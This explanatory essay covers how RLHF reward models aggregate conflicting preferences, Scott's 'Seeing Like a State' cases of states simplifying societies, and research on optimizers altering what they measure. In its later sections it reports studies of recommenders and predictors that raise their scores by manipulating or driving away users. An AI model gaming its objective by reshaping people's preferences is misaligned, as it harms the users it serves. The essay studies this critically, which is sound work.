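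Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which compromise a reward model learns when people's preferences differ. They use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects people's choices but isn't among the model's inputs, such as an annotator's income, mood or understanding of the instructions. They proved that when hidden context is present, the reward model ranks answers by their *Borda count*. Under this voting rule, each voter gives an option one point for every option they rank below it, and the option with the highest average wins.

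At the best fit, each answer's average predicted win rate against the alternatives equals its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores rank the answers by their actual win rates, which is the Borda order.

Suppose 60% of people rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. The Borda scores are:

- A: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 0 = 1.2
- B: 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4
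- C: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.4

So B wins, even though 60% of people prefer A to B. A reward model fitted to these choices would predict that about 58% of people prefer B to A, when only 40% do. It would also predict that 82% prefer B to C, when everyone does. The two errors offset each other, so B's total is correct.

Now suppose the second group is still 40% of the population but only 10% of the annotators. A scores 1.8 and B scores 1.1, so training favours A, the answer that two in five people like least. This happens whenever the second group makes up less than a third of the sample. The developers could not tell from the recorded choices that their sample was unrepresentative.

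The result also depends on which answers are compared. If the groups make up 70% and 30% of annotators, A wins by 1.4 to 1.3. If developers then add a paraphrase of C, which everyone ranks just below C itself, B wins by 2.3 to 2.1, even though no annotator has changed their mind. Language models produce many such near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction that gives less weight to answers that closely resemble others, but someone still has to decide what counts as close.

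Developers can also change the voting rule unintentionally. According to Halpern and colleagues, many replace each split vote with the majority's choice before training. With the original split, A would then win because it beats each rival 60 to 40. Borda counts can also reward dishonesty, since the larger group could make A win by pretending to prefer C to B. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) studies rules that remove this incentive, such as following the preferences of one randomly chosen annotator.

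The Borda theorem assumes unlimited comparisons and a separate score for every answer. A real reward model has to score answers that nobody has compared, so changing one score changes many others. Halpern and colleagues show that such a model can give a lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers.

### When a minority cares more

Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that helps American students apply to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a federal aid programme for students from low-income families. If 80 of every 100 users lose 1 point of usefulness from seeing this information and the other 20 gain 30 points each, showing it adds a net 520 points. But users prefer the answer without it in 80% of comparisons, so training teaches the chatbot to leave it out.

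If the 20 students gained only 2 points each, showing the information would lower the total by 40 points, but the comparisons would look the same. This is why no method can always recover average usefulness from comparisons alone, as Siththaranjan and colleagues proved. The Borda ranking matches the average when hidden differences spread people's opinions of every answer in the same way, but income doesn't affect opinions of answers with and without grant information in the same way. They also point out that giving more weight to strong preferences is dangerous, because the people with the most extreme preferences may want something harmful.

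Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the real Anthropic comparisons that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar later used. They combined the helpful and harmless halves of the data, which made the annotators' goal hidden context. They then gave the reward models pairs of answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained only on harmlessness preferred the harmful answer 3.7% of the time, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data. They also trained a model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, and judged answers by the low end of that range. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%.

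Developers have more options if they record who made each choice. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) shows that they can make a partial correction even if they know only which pairs of comparisons came from the same person. With fuller information about each group's preferences, developers can use Wojtowicz and colleagues' method to choose the model with the highest average welfare while limiting how much any group loses. That limit protects only groups whose preferences the developers have recorded.

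### Judgments that change

Even a complete record of someone's choices may not stay accurate for long. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should get a kidney when only one was available. They analysed the answers of 404 people who passed every attention check and completed three to five sessions over up to two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, and six cases came up twice in every session.

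On average, people changed their answers to a repeated case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. Keswani and colleagues also trained a separate model to predict each person's choices. The models' error rate was 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and apparent reasoning both shifted than for people who were steady in both.

Some participants relied on fewer facts about the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, in which case a developer should probably follow their later choices, or they may have been tired, in which case the developer should probably follow the earlier ones. The developer can't tell from the choices which it was. The participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and doctors might be more consistent.

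Some answers may not express a preference. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often answer questions on which they have no opinion. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing data, the majority verdict about harm reversed for 18.6% of prompts, so the inconsistency was not just random noise that averages out.

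But filtering out inconsistent people could create a new gap. In the kidney study, people who took more facts about the patients into account gave less stable answers. If the same is true of people who rate chatbots, the filter would tend to remove those who weigh the most considerations.

### People who give no feedback

A landlord asks a chatbot for a letter to a tenant who is behind on rent and picks the more threatening of two drafts. The tenant has to read the letter but has no vote on it. People who don't use chatbots also have no vote, and future people and animals can never have one. The Borda formula gives them all zero weight, so their interests count only as far as annotators care about them.

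Annotators care about others to some extent. Participants in the kidney study chose on behalf of other people. In the PRISM survey, 21% of respondents asked for AI that keeps people safe, and some of them were thinking of people other than the user. Only 11 of the 1,500 respondents mentioned protecting the environment, though more might have if the survey had asked about it.

Developers can also speak for absent people by writing instructions. Anthropic asked some annotators to judge harmlessness, which can involve considering harm to third parties. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote a principle Anthropic wrote for training its Claude models, which favors the response least likely to seem harmful or offensive to a non-Western audience. A model predicts what that audience would think, and nobody from the audience has to confirm the prediction.

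Neither the PRISM analysis nor the work on Borda counts tested how finished models treat tenants, future people or animals. Together they give a reason to expect models to neglect people or animals that annotators are indifferent to and the instructions don't mention, but they can't show how common this neglect is.

### Does every preference need recording?

Shirali and colleagues suggest that a single policy may be preferable to a model for every taste where a common standard of truth or safety matters more than individual preferences. The Borda count is a defensible way to choose that policy. In the 60/40 example, B is everyone's first or second choice, while A is the last choice of 40%.

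Compromise between users can favour bland answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of users strongly want long summaries, a third strongly want short ones, and the rest slightly prefer medium ones. Medium summaries win, although they have the lowest average value. Users prefer them to each alternative only 50.3% of the time, but strong optimization can turn a small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour.

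Some preferences arguably shouldn't count at face value. Kanwal and Tran (2026) point out in *Constructive Alignment* that public health programmes treat a smoker's wish for cigarettes as partly a product of addiction and misinformation, and that feminist scholars make similar arguments about preferences formed under inequality. So a reward model that leaves out a preference isn't necessarily wrong. But standard training doesn't examine where a preference came from, so the majority's preferences can outweigh a poor student's wish for grant information as easily as someone else's wish for help with a crime.

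Kanwal and Tran mainly argue that people form their preferences partly by making choices and using technology. For example, people favour a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the equivalent death rate. If they are right, no survey could collect everyone's values in advance, however many people it reached, and a model trained on one group's choices may influence what other people come to want. A student who never hears about the Pell Grant can't ask about it, and her later ratings won't show that anything was missing.

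## What happened when states remade societies to be easier to measure?

A chatbot that influences what its users want also changes what its developers are trying to measure. Governments have done the same on a far larger scale, often deliberately. James C. Scott collected cases in *Seeing Like a State* (2020, first published in 1998). He argues that premodern rulers knew very little about their subjects. A king who didn't know how much grain a district grew might tax it into revolt, or overlook wealth he could have used. States learned more partly by keeping better records and partly by changing society so that it was easier to record.

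### A forest planted to fit the tables

Scott's main example is the scientific forestry that officials in Prussia and Saxony developed between about 1765 and 1800. The crown wanted a steady income from timber, and wood was running short. Foresters had been dividing each forest into equal plots, one for each year a tree takes to grow, and cutting one plot a year. But the valuable large trees were spread unevenly, so equal plots didn't give equal harvests.

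Johann Gottlieb Beckmann tried counting the trees instead. His assistants walked side by side through a sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree, and marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour. If they set out with 300 nails of one colour and came back with 120, the plot had 180 trees of that size. Mathematicians calculated how much saleable wood a standard tree of each size contained by treating the trunk as a cone, and checked their answers against real trees. A trunk 40 centimetres across at the base and 24 metres tall holds about one cubic metre, so 180 of those trees would hold about 180 cubic metres. If the plot covered a fiftieth of the forest, the whole forest would have about 9,000 cubic metres of wood in trees of that size. Foresters arranged these figures in tables by tree size and age and used them to predict a forest's growth and yield.

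The tables left out nearly everything that earned the crown no money, including the leaves that peasants fed to their cattle and the bark they used for medicine. These omissions did the forest no harm until foresters began creating new forests to suit the tables. They cleared the underbrush, reduced the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. Norway spruce and Scotch pine largely replaced the broadleaf trees that had made up about three quarters of the old forest.

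The first generation of trees, which could take eighty years to mature, was a great success. The new forests reversed the decline in the wood supply, earned more from the same land and were ready to cut sooner. Inexperienced crews could manage them by following a few rules. Foresters could also test fertilizers properly because the trees in a stand were so alike. But the peasants lost their grazing, food and medicines.

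Later generations of pure spruce grew less well. A forestry expert whom Scott quotes put the loss at 20 to 30% of production over two or three generations. The first spruces had grown in soil that the old mixed forest had built up, and a forest floor without dead wood and litter didn't replenish it. Storms felled trees of the same age together, and insects that specialize in spruce multiplied. Foresters put up nesting boxes for owls and woodpeckers and had schoolchildren look after transplanted ant colonies, but they went on planting a single species.

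In Neth's example, beauty never affects the happiness that the optimizer maximizes, whereas soil did affect timber, though only after about a century. Even a forester who understood this might have gone ahead. If the crown discounted future income at 3% a year, money arriving eighty years later would count for about a tenth as much, so losing a quarter of the second harvest would matter only as much as losing a little over 2% of the first. Better knowledge of the soil would have helped only if somebody also cared about the distant future, or about the peasants.

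### Changing the record or changing the world

Beckmann's nails simplified the record of the forest, while planting spruce in rows simplified the forest itself. A state can do one without the other, though people often confuse them. Scott gives an example in *The Trouble with the View from Above*, the Cato Unbound essay that opened an online debate about his book. People in Durham, Connecticut, call the road to Guilford the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road. Several other towns also have a Durham Road. On state maps the road between Durham and Guilford is Route 77, which lets an ambulance find the right one. The number didn't change the road, and residents kept their own names for it.

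A simplified record can do damage once officials enforce it. Suppose one family ploughs a field and its neighbours have the right to graze animals there after the harvest. A land register with space for one owner per plot leaves out the neighbours' right. They can still graze their animals at first, but they lose that right when a court relies on the register to settle a dispute.

Surnames are a milder example. When Florence took a census in 1427, most Tuscans had no family name. A third of households in the city gave a second name, compared with a tenth in the countryside, where the state had less contact with people. Scott attributes the census's failure largely to foot-dragging by Tuscans, who knew it was for collecting taxes and conscripting men. Later states made permanent surnames a condition of citizenship. People had to take a new name so that clerks could identify them, though neighbours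 could go on using nicknames.

Sometimes the people being measured change their own surroundings in response. France once taxed houses by the number of doors and windows, which an assessor could count from outside to estimate roughly how big the house was. Peasants therefore built houses with as few openings as possible. The government did not intend to create dark, airless homes, but according to Scott, they affected rural health for more than a century.

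A record can start out false and become true. When the Dutch arrived in Batavia, now Jakarta, they classified a varied group of residents as "Chinese", although these people didn't describe themselves that way. The Dutch gave them separate courts, schools, police and headmen. After about sixty years, people in this group had come to see themselves as Chinese. An inspector who checked the register then would have found it accurate, but couldn't have told from this whether it was accurate when the Dutch drew it up.

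### Villages in Tanzania

Most Tanzanians in the 1960s lived on scattered farms. In 1967 the ruling party called on them to form *ujamaa* ("familyhood") villages, where they would live and work together. According to *Les villages tanzaniens ujamaa 40 ans plus tard* (Askew, 2008), President Julius Nyerere justified the villages by saying they would make it easier for the government to provide clinics, schools and clean water.

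Joining the villages was supposed to be voluntary, but *Peasants and Bureaucrats* (Coulson, 1975) records that by 1968 local politicians in Handeni and West Lake were already starting villages by force or threats. That October, Nyerere issued a paper saying that nobody could be forced into an ujamaa village. From 1969, government departments placed as many of their projects as they could in the villages, which gave people a reason to join and left those who stayed on their farms with less. Even so, by 1970 only a little over 500,000 people, fewer than one in twenty on the mainland, had joined a village by choice, according to an estimate by the scholar Mahmood Mamdani cited in African Arguments' *Tanzania* (2020).

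The party then dropped the promise. African Arguments dates compulsory relocation to 1972, while *Self-Reliance and the State* (Lal, 2014) dates it to 1973. Officials and militia took families to new sites, and in some places burned their old houses so they couldn't return. In Scott's account, planners liked villages laid out in rows along roads, where officials could find people, teach them and supervise their farming. Farmers who knew what would grow in their old fields had to start again on unfamiliar soil, sometimes a long way from water. Local officials could easily report how many people they had moved, but it took several harvests to find out whether a site could feed its residents.

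By 1979 about 14 million people, or 91% of the rural population, lived in the official villages. Estimates of how many had moved are lower and vary widely. Scott says the government forcibly relocated at least five million, while Askew puts the total moved between 1967 and 1977 at about ten million. The counts differ partly because the government registered some existing settlements as villages, so their residents did not move.

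Lal describes how the policy had unravelled by the late 1970s. Tanzania had to import large amounts of food in the mid-1970s, but drought and high oil prices struck at the same time, so it's hard to say how much resettlement contributed to the shortage.

The villages also had benefits. *Engendering Villagization*, a study based on the recollections of women in the Lindi region, describes lasting gains for women even from forced resettlement. In *State-Building in a Diverse Society*, Carlitz, Morjaria and colleagues (2022) compared Tanzanians whose age and home area gave them more or less exposure to the policy. Those with more exposure identified more strongly with the nation, saw the state as more legitimate and were more likely to marry across ethnic lines, but they demanded less democratic accountability. Carlitz and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that schools changed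 what they taught. If so, the government might have achieved much of this without burning people's houses, although children would still have needed to live within reach of a school.

### When simplification turns into disaster

In *Seeing Like a State*, Scott says four conditions together produce the worst disasters. Officials simplify nature or society so that they can administer it. They hold what he calls a *high-modernist* ideology, a strong confidence that experts can redesign life on scientific lines. The state is authoritarian enough to impose the design by force, and the society is too weak to resist. Scott doesn't claim that simplification always ends badly.

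Tanzania in 1973 met all four of Scott's conditions to some degree. Florence attempted an ambitious census in 1427, but Tuscans didn't cooperate and the plan came to little. German villagers kept grazing animals and taking firewood in the new forests, and no government had enough guards to stop them, so the forests never matched the foresters' plans. Scott chose most of his cases because they went wrong, rather than simplifications that did little harm, such as road numbers and standard weights, so his cases can't show how often simplification leads to disaster.

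Scott argues that planners often destroy *metis*, a Greek word he uses for practical knowledge gained by doing something in a particular place. For example, Squanto, a Native American, reportedly told English settlers in New England to plant maize when the oak leaves were the size of a squirrel's ear. An almanac's fixed date will be wrong in a late spring, but the advice still works because the oak leaves come out late too. It only helps people who live near the right oaks, however. Scott adds that we shouldn't automatically defer to local knowledge, since local customs often include oppression.

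### Was measurement to blame for the spruce?

Some historians doubt that the forestry story illustrates what Scott says it does. Frank Uekötter, writing about monoculture generally in *The Magic of One* (2011), argues that there was never a scientific theory of monoculture, only a practice, which then gave scientists problems to work on. If that holds for forests, profit drove the planting and the science followed. Scott's own account partly supports this reading. Foresters first planted Norway spruce to restore overused land, and kept planting it because the first harvest was so profitable. Some foresters also did consider ecology. The Bavarian forester Karl Gayer was campaigning for mixed forests in the 1880s, and early twentieth-century foresters in Sweden and the United States often wrote about ecological concerns.

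The loss of 20 to 30% compares later spruce with the first spruce, not with the mixed forest that came before. People had already badly overcut much of that forest, so even a disappointing second crop of spruce could have produced more timber. Scott also says that the word *Waldsterben*, "forest death", entered German for the worst cases, but Germans mainly used it in the 1980s for damage they blamed on air pollution.

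The peasants lost their grazing whether or not the spruce grew well. Scott's evidence that the crown harmed people and species it ignored is therefore stronger than his evidence that it defeated its own purpose. His evidence about motive is weaker still, because straight rows are cheaper to plant and fell as well as easier to count, and a forester who cared only about cost would have planted the same rows.

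### What people gain from being counted

The economist J. Bradford DeLong, replying to Scott in the Cato Unbound debate, describes the Roman Empire under Justinian in the sixth century, when great landlords were hiring the emperor's soldiers as private enforcers. A tenant named Anoup, whose cattle had died, wrote to his landlord, Flavius Apion, to beg for mercy over his debts, and called himself a slave although he wasn't one. Justinian knew little about what happened on such estates, and DeLong sees no sign that Anoup found the emperor's ignorance liberating. Better records might not have helped Anoup, though, because Flavius Apion had also run the emperor's bureaucracy.

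Another participant, Donald Boudreaux, points out that Americans can borrow from strangers partly because lenders use Social Security numbers to tell borrowers apart. Timothy Lee answers that Scott's cases differ because they involve compulsion. Computers on the internet follow strict common standards, but their owners adopted those standards because they wanted to connect, and people could still keep several identities or none. Scott replies that legibility is a capacity that is good or bad depending on how it is used. When France replaced its medieval estates with uniform citizenship, the change gave people equal rights but also allowed Napoleon to conscript them.

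In poor countries, people can miss out on help because the government hasn't counted them. In *Poor Numbers* (2013), the economic historian Morten Jerven describes how Ghana's statisticians revised their methods in 2010 and found that the economy was about 60% larger than they had thought. The revision moved Ghana from low-income to middle-income status, which affects access to cheap loans, although people's lives hadn't changed. Jerven found that underfunded statistical offices often had reasonable records of goods that passed through official hands, such as export crops, but guessed at much of the rest, including food that farmers grew for themselves. A government working from such guesses can't easily tell which district most needs a clinic. In 2020, many of Togo's poorest people missed out on emergency aid because the country had no household register.

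### Fingerprints for food in Jharkhand

India's largest social protection programme provides subsidized food through local shops. Some dealers record sales that never took place and sell the grain elsewhere. To stop this, the state of Jharkhand began requiring customers to prove their identity with a fingerprint, which a machine matched against Aadhaar, the national identity database. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2025) evaluated the change through an experiment that randomized which areas got the new system first.

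The fingerprint check didn't reduce leakage on its own. A dealer could still give a genuine customer less than the machine recorded. Households that hadn't linked an identity number to their ration card beforehand lost about 10% of their benefits.

The state then began using the machines' sales records to decide how much grain to send. Suppose a shop receives 100 sacks a month, hands out 80 and illegally sells 20. The machine records only the 80 sacks handed out, so the state assumes that the other 20 are still in the shop and sends only 80 the next month. Customers still get their 80 sacks if the dealer stops stealing, but only 60 if he keeps illegally selling 20.

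Leakage fell substantially, but between a fifth and a third of the reduction in grain came out of what households received. At some point during the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate recipients lost access to benefits. The randomized comparison covers only the fingerprint requirement, so the evidence on the later stage depends more on assumptions about what would have happened without it.

An official who looked only at the amount of grain saved would have counted a family that went without its ration the same as a prevented theft. The researchers told the two apart by surveying households. The state could have reduced the harm by counting the actual stock in each shop before it cut deliveries.

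### What officials write down after listening

Agencies that use AI often invite public comment, which should help them learn about things missing from their data. In *Govern, Map, Measure, Absorb*, Pandey and Saxena (2026) read 22 documents about three American cases to see what happened to such comments after they were recorded.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses software to score families when someone reports suspected child maltreatment. The county cites six project meetings as evidence of community engagement. An evaluation lists those consulted: staff, service providers, advocacy groups, foundations and a family court judge. No document shows that families whose data the software uses took part. A 2019 study, co-written by one of the software's developers, reported that affected families had objected that such tools treat poverty as a sign of bad parenting. The county neither accepts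 nor rejects this objection in its documents.

The score also left out some of what the county's workers knew, which Scott would probably call metis. Pandey and Saxena cite research that found a 20% disparity between the rates at which the algorithm alone would have selected reports about Black and white children for investigation. Workers using their own judgement reduced that disparity to 9%.

In 2020, the activist Tawana Petty told Detroit's city council that police were using racially biased facial recognition on Black residents while mostly white cities were banning it. A councilmember explained his vote to keep the system by saying that victims of crime wanted every available tool. Pandey and Saxena argue that the council had turned a criticism of whom the city watches into one preference to weigh against others.

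Oakland, California, has a stronger rule. Before approving surveillance technology, its council must consider a privacy commission's advice and determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers without full-time staff, and a lawsuit alleged that the police had withheld documents the commission requested.

Pandey and Saxena conclude that agencies fall into a *legibility trap*, keeping the input that fits their forms and losing the input that would most constrain them. Allegheny supports this best, because the families' objection never reached the official record. Detroit is a weaker example, because the council heard the demand to drop the system and voted it down, so fuller minutes wouldn't have changed the result. The researchers also picked the three cases to illustrate different parts of their argument, and they settled disagreements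 about coding by discussion without reporting how often they had agreed. Oakland suggests that it helps to give an outside body a legal role in the decision before the agency acts.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The crown's foresters acted like the optimizers in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Their proxy was timber revenue. Oaks, underbrush and grazing took up land that could grow spruce, so the foresters removed them, though they meant the peasants no harm. The clinic's booking agent might similarly stop offering slots by phone if it found that online bookings led to fewer gaps in the schedule. Its records would then be complete because the patients who needed the phone had left.

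The comparison is weaker on power, because Tanzania's government could send militia and a booking agent can do only what the clinic allows. On the other hand, states depended on thousands of officials and subjects who could stall, as the Tuscans did, while software can apply a new rule to every patient overnight. Governments also have several aims and can change them. Nyerere banned forced resettlement in 1968, and his government imposed it a few years later. An optimizer with a fixed objective will change what it does only if that raises its score.

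The largest difference between the Prussian foresters and an AI system is how much detail each can handle. The foresters had nails, paper tables and a few clerks, so they could survey a whole forest only by ignoring most of its detail. An AI system with aerial photographs could keep a separate record for every oak, and a language model could read all the grazing agreements. Such a system would have less need to simplify the forest to measure it. But the foresters also valued uniform trees because they knew how such trees would respond to fertilizer and when they would be ready to cut. That predictability could be useful even to an optimizer that can already measure everything. Researchers have begun to study formally when optimizers would alter what they measure.

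## Do optimizers have reason to make the world easier to measure?

Suppose a music service scores its recommender on how often it correctly predicts the next song a listener will play. The recommender is right 90% of the time for half the listeners and 60% for the other half, so its overall accuracy is 75%. It could raise that figure by collecting more data, such as the time of day or whether the listener is at work. It could play people so much of one kind of music that their tastes narrow. Or it could serve the less predictable half so badly that they leave, which would raise accuracy to 90% even if its predictions got no better.

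The score doesn't distinguish between these methods, but collecting data is the only one that leaves the listeners unchanged. Narrowing their tastes is closer to what the Prussian foresters did when they replaced mixed woodland with spruce.

### Gathering more information

An agent has a reason to find something out if knowing it would lead to better decisions. The size of the improvement is the *value of information*. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of an app that recommends how many calories to eat. The right number depends on how active the user is, which the app can't measure, so it relies on a step count. Knowing the user's real activity would improve the app's recommendations, but an estimate of walking distance calculated from the same step count would not.

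The clinic's booking agent could calculate the value of such knowledge. Suppose it can ask a second patient to wait on standby in case the first doesn't come. It gets 1 point for a filled slot and loses half a point for sending a standby patient home. If 80% of patients turn up, the agent averages 0.8 points per slot without standbys and 0.6 with them, so it shouldn't use them. With advance information about who will turn up, it could call a standby only when needed and get 1 point every time. The information is therefore worth 0.2 points per slot, and phoning patients the day before is worthwhile if each call lowers the score by less than that.

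The agent has no similar reason to ask whether an appointment costs a patient half a day's pay, unless the answer helps predict who will turn up. The value of information can lead an optimizer to measure much more of the world, but only the parts that affect its score.

### A coin that responds to its forecast

More data can't remove real uncertainty about what someone will do, but influencing the person sometimes can. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) consider a recommender whose designers want it to suit users' interests without using polarising posts to make their clicks more predictable. To test whether it has an incentive to change users' opinions, they ask whether a user shown the same posts would click differently if she held the opinions that other posts would have given her. If so, the recommender can affect its score by changing her opinions. The test can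 reveal an incentive, but not how strong it is in practice.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) studies predictions that influence the outcomes they predict. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default might charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The paper includes an example that is simple enough to calculate, a coin whose odds depend on the forecast. Before each toss, a model receives a clue X, which is 1 when heads is more likely and −1 when tails is.

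forecast chance of heads = 1/2 + θX

actual chance of heads = 1/2 + μX + εθX

Here μ is how informative the clue is by itself, θ is how heavily the model relies on it, and ε is how strongly the forecast affects the coin. Let μ and ε both be 0.2. If the forecast had no influence, the likelier side would come up 70% of the time.

A model trained on that coin would set θ to 0.2 and forecast 70%. But using the forecast moves the real odds to 74%, so the developers retrain the model, which moves the odds to 74.8%. Repeated retraining settles at θ = μ/(1 − ε) = 0.25, where the forecast and the real odds are both 75%. Perdomo and colleagues call this point *performatively stable*, because retraining no longer changes the model.

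A different model would score better. If p is the real chance of the likelier side and f is the forecast, the expected squared error is:

p(1 − p) + (p − f)²

The first term measures how unpredictable the coin is, and the second measures how far the forecast is from the real odds. At the stable point, the first term is 0.1875 and the second is 0. The lowest possible error comes at θ = μ/(1 − 2ε), or about 0.333. That model forecasts 83.3%, which pushes the real odds up to only 76.7%. The wrong forecast adds 0.0044 to the error, but the coin is now more predictable, which cuts the first term to 0.1789 and brings the total to 0.1833.

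| Influence of the forecast | Model | Forecast | Real odds | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Either | 70% | 70% | 0.2100 |
| ε = 0.2 | After repeated retraining | 75% | 75% | 0.1875 |
| ε = 0.2 | Lowest error | 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.1833 |
| ε = −0.2 | After repeated retraining | 66.7% | 66.7% | 0.2222 |
| ε = −0.2 | Lowest error | 64.3% | 67.1% | 0.2214 |

In the last two rows ε is negative, so a confident forecast makes the outcome less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that predicts which patients will soon be readmitted and gives them extra care, which keeps some of them out of hospital. The best-scoring model understates the odds, because a weaker forecast has less influence and so leaves the outcome slightly easier to predict. If the figures described high-risk patients, choosing the most accurate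 model would raise readmissions slightly, from 66.7% to 67.1%. The hospital would presumably prefer a forecast that turns out wrong because its staff acted on it.

The exaggeration reduces the error by only about 2% here, compared with 11% from ordinary retraining, which doesn't aim to influence the coin. Perdomo and colleagues also prove that the stable and best-scoring models must be close together if the score is well behaved and the data don't change too sharply in response to the model.

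The best-scoring model is also harder to find than a stable one. Developers can check whether a model is stable by retraining it once on the data it produces. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains that to confirm a model has the lowest error, they have to know how outcomes would respond to every other model they might have used. Ordinary retraining doesn't provide that knowledge, so a system that could score better by influencing people may never learn to do it.

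### When training reveals the incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) investigated which training methods lead algorithms to learn to change their own data. They call a change in an algorithm's data that its own behaviour causes *auto-induced distributional shift*. Such changes can be desirable. For example, a good collision alarm reduces the number of collisions in its data. They call an incentive *hidden* if acting on it would improve performance but the algorithm learns as though the incentive didn't exist.

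In one of their tests, an agent chooses in each round to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more in that round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. The researchers trained agents on the current round's reward alone, so the agents should have learned to defect, and with ordinary training they nearly always did.

The results changed under *population-based training*, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often produced agents that cooperated. An agent that cooperated in the last round begins the current one with an advantage, so it is more likely to be copied, even though its own training never rewards it for planning ahead. In a second test, a model could make one number easier to predict by deliberately misjudging another. Again, models often learned to do this under population-based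 training but not under ordinary training.

Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each action, sometimes led an agent to follow the incentive even without a population. In three of five runs, the agent cooperated 80 to 90% of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so its cooperative rounds tended to follow other cooperative rounds, which made cooperating look better than it was.

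Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news recommender. Showing users a topic increased their interest in it, and users who disliked what they saw became less likely to return. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner but also changed users' interests faster and further. The user base typically shrank to a single type within a few hundred steps. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those trained this way caused more change at the same accuracy. The researchers built these effects on users into the environment, so the experiment shows how a training method can amplify them but not how common they are.

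They also tried moving agents between copies of the environment, so that any change an agent makes benefits another agent instead. This nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news recommender.

A company that releases several versions of a product and keeps the one with the best long-term figures is doing something similar to population-based training. Even if each version learns only from immediate clicks, the company might still select the one that changes users in the most profitable way.

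The result also depends on how long the company waits before comparing models. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model*, point out that people usually need time to adjust to a model. Suppose the coin's odds start at 75% and move halfway toward their new long-run level each week. Switching to the exaggerated forecast of 83.3% first raises the error from 0.1875 to 0.1944, because the odds haven't moved yet. The error falls to 0.1889 after one week and 0.1861 after two. A developer who compared the two models after one week would therefore reject the exaggerated forecast, but would keep it after two. Izzo and colleagues' method estimates the long-run effect from recent responses, so a developer who used it wouldn't have to wait.

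### Recommenders that change their users

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could drift. Users with certain tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. They compared a recommender trained on immediate engagement with one trained by reinforcement learning on long-term engagement. They also trained one that was penalized for moving users away from their original tastes, or from the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations.

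| Recommender | Engagement | Value judged by users' original tastes |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 |
| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 |
| Long-term engagement with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 |

The long-term recommender pushed users' tastes into one small region. Judged by their original tastes, its recommendations had slightly negative value. The short-term recommender pushed users the same way, but less strongly. Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on the incentive, and they acknowledge that not every real setting is like this. They also assumed, borrowing from economics, that users' tastes drift toward those the users expect the recommender to satisfy.

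*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) shows that short horizons are safer in some cases but not in others. In one example, a longer horizon gives a recommender reason to show Bob conspiracy theories. He rates the first at −100 points, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one at +100, so the recommender breaks even over two steps and gains over three or more. A short horizon is worse in the case of clickbait, which wins a click now but loses the user's trust later. A recommender that optimizes only for the next click will choose clickbait every time, while one with a longer horizon may avoid it. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for that reason.

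Carroll and colleagues prove that, in a simple class of cases, a system with a long enough planning horizon always has an incentive to influence its user's preferences. In these cases, the user has two possible sets of preferences and can't switch back, and the system maximizes satisfaction as the user feels it at the time. Influenced users must also provide more reward per step on average. However, the theorem covers users who become easier to satisfy, and they needn't become easier to predict, since their new tastes could be wildly erratic.

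Field evidence is more limited. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a platform that ran a temporary campaign to promote social good. The platform's recommender learned from people's behaviour during the campaign and changed the mix of content it showed them, which made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. This is strong evidence that recommenders can turn a brief change in behaviour into a lasting one. But the campaign may have revealed interests that people already had, in which case the recommender learned about their tastes without changing them.

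People also change their behaviour deliberately. *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024) used a survey and a laboratory experiment with a custom music player to test whether people adapt to a recommendation algorithm. It found that they commonly do, to shape what the algorithm shows them later. Someone might skip a children's song she is enjoying so that the service doesn't fill her playlist with more of them, which would change her clicks but not her taste. Other users may exaggerate their preferences so that the service can infer them more easily and give better recommendations.

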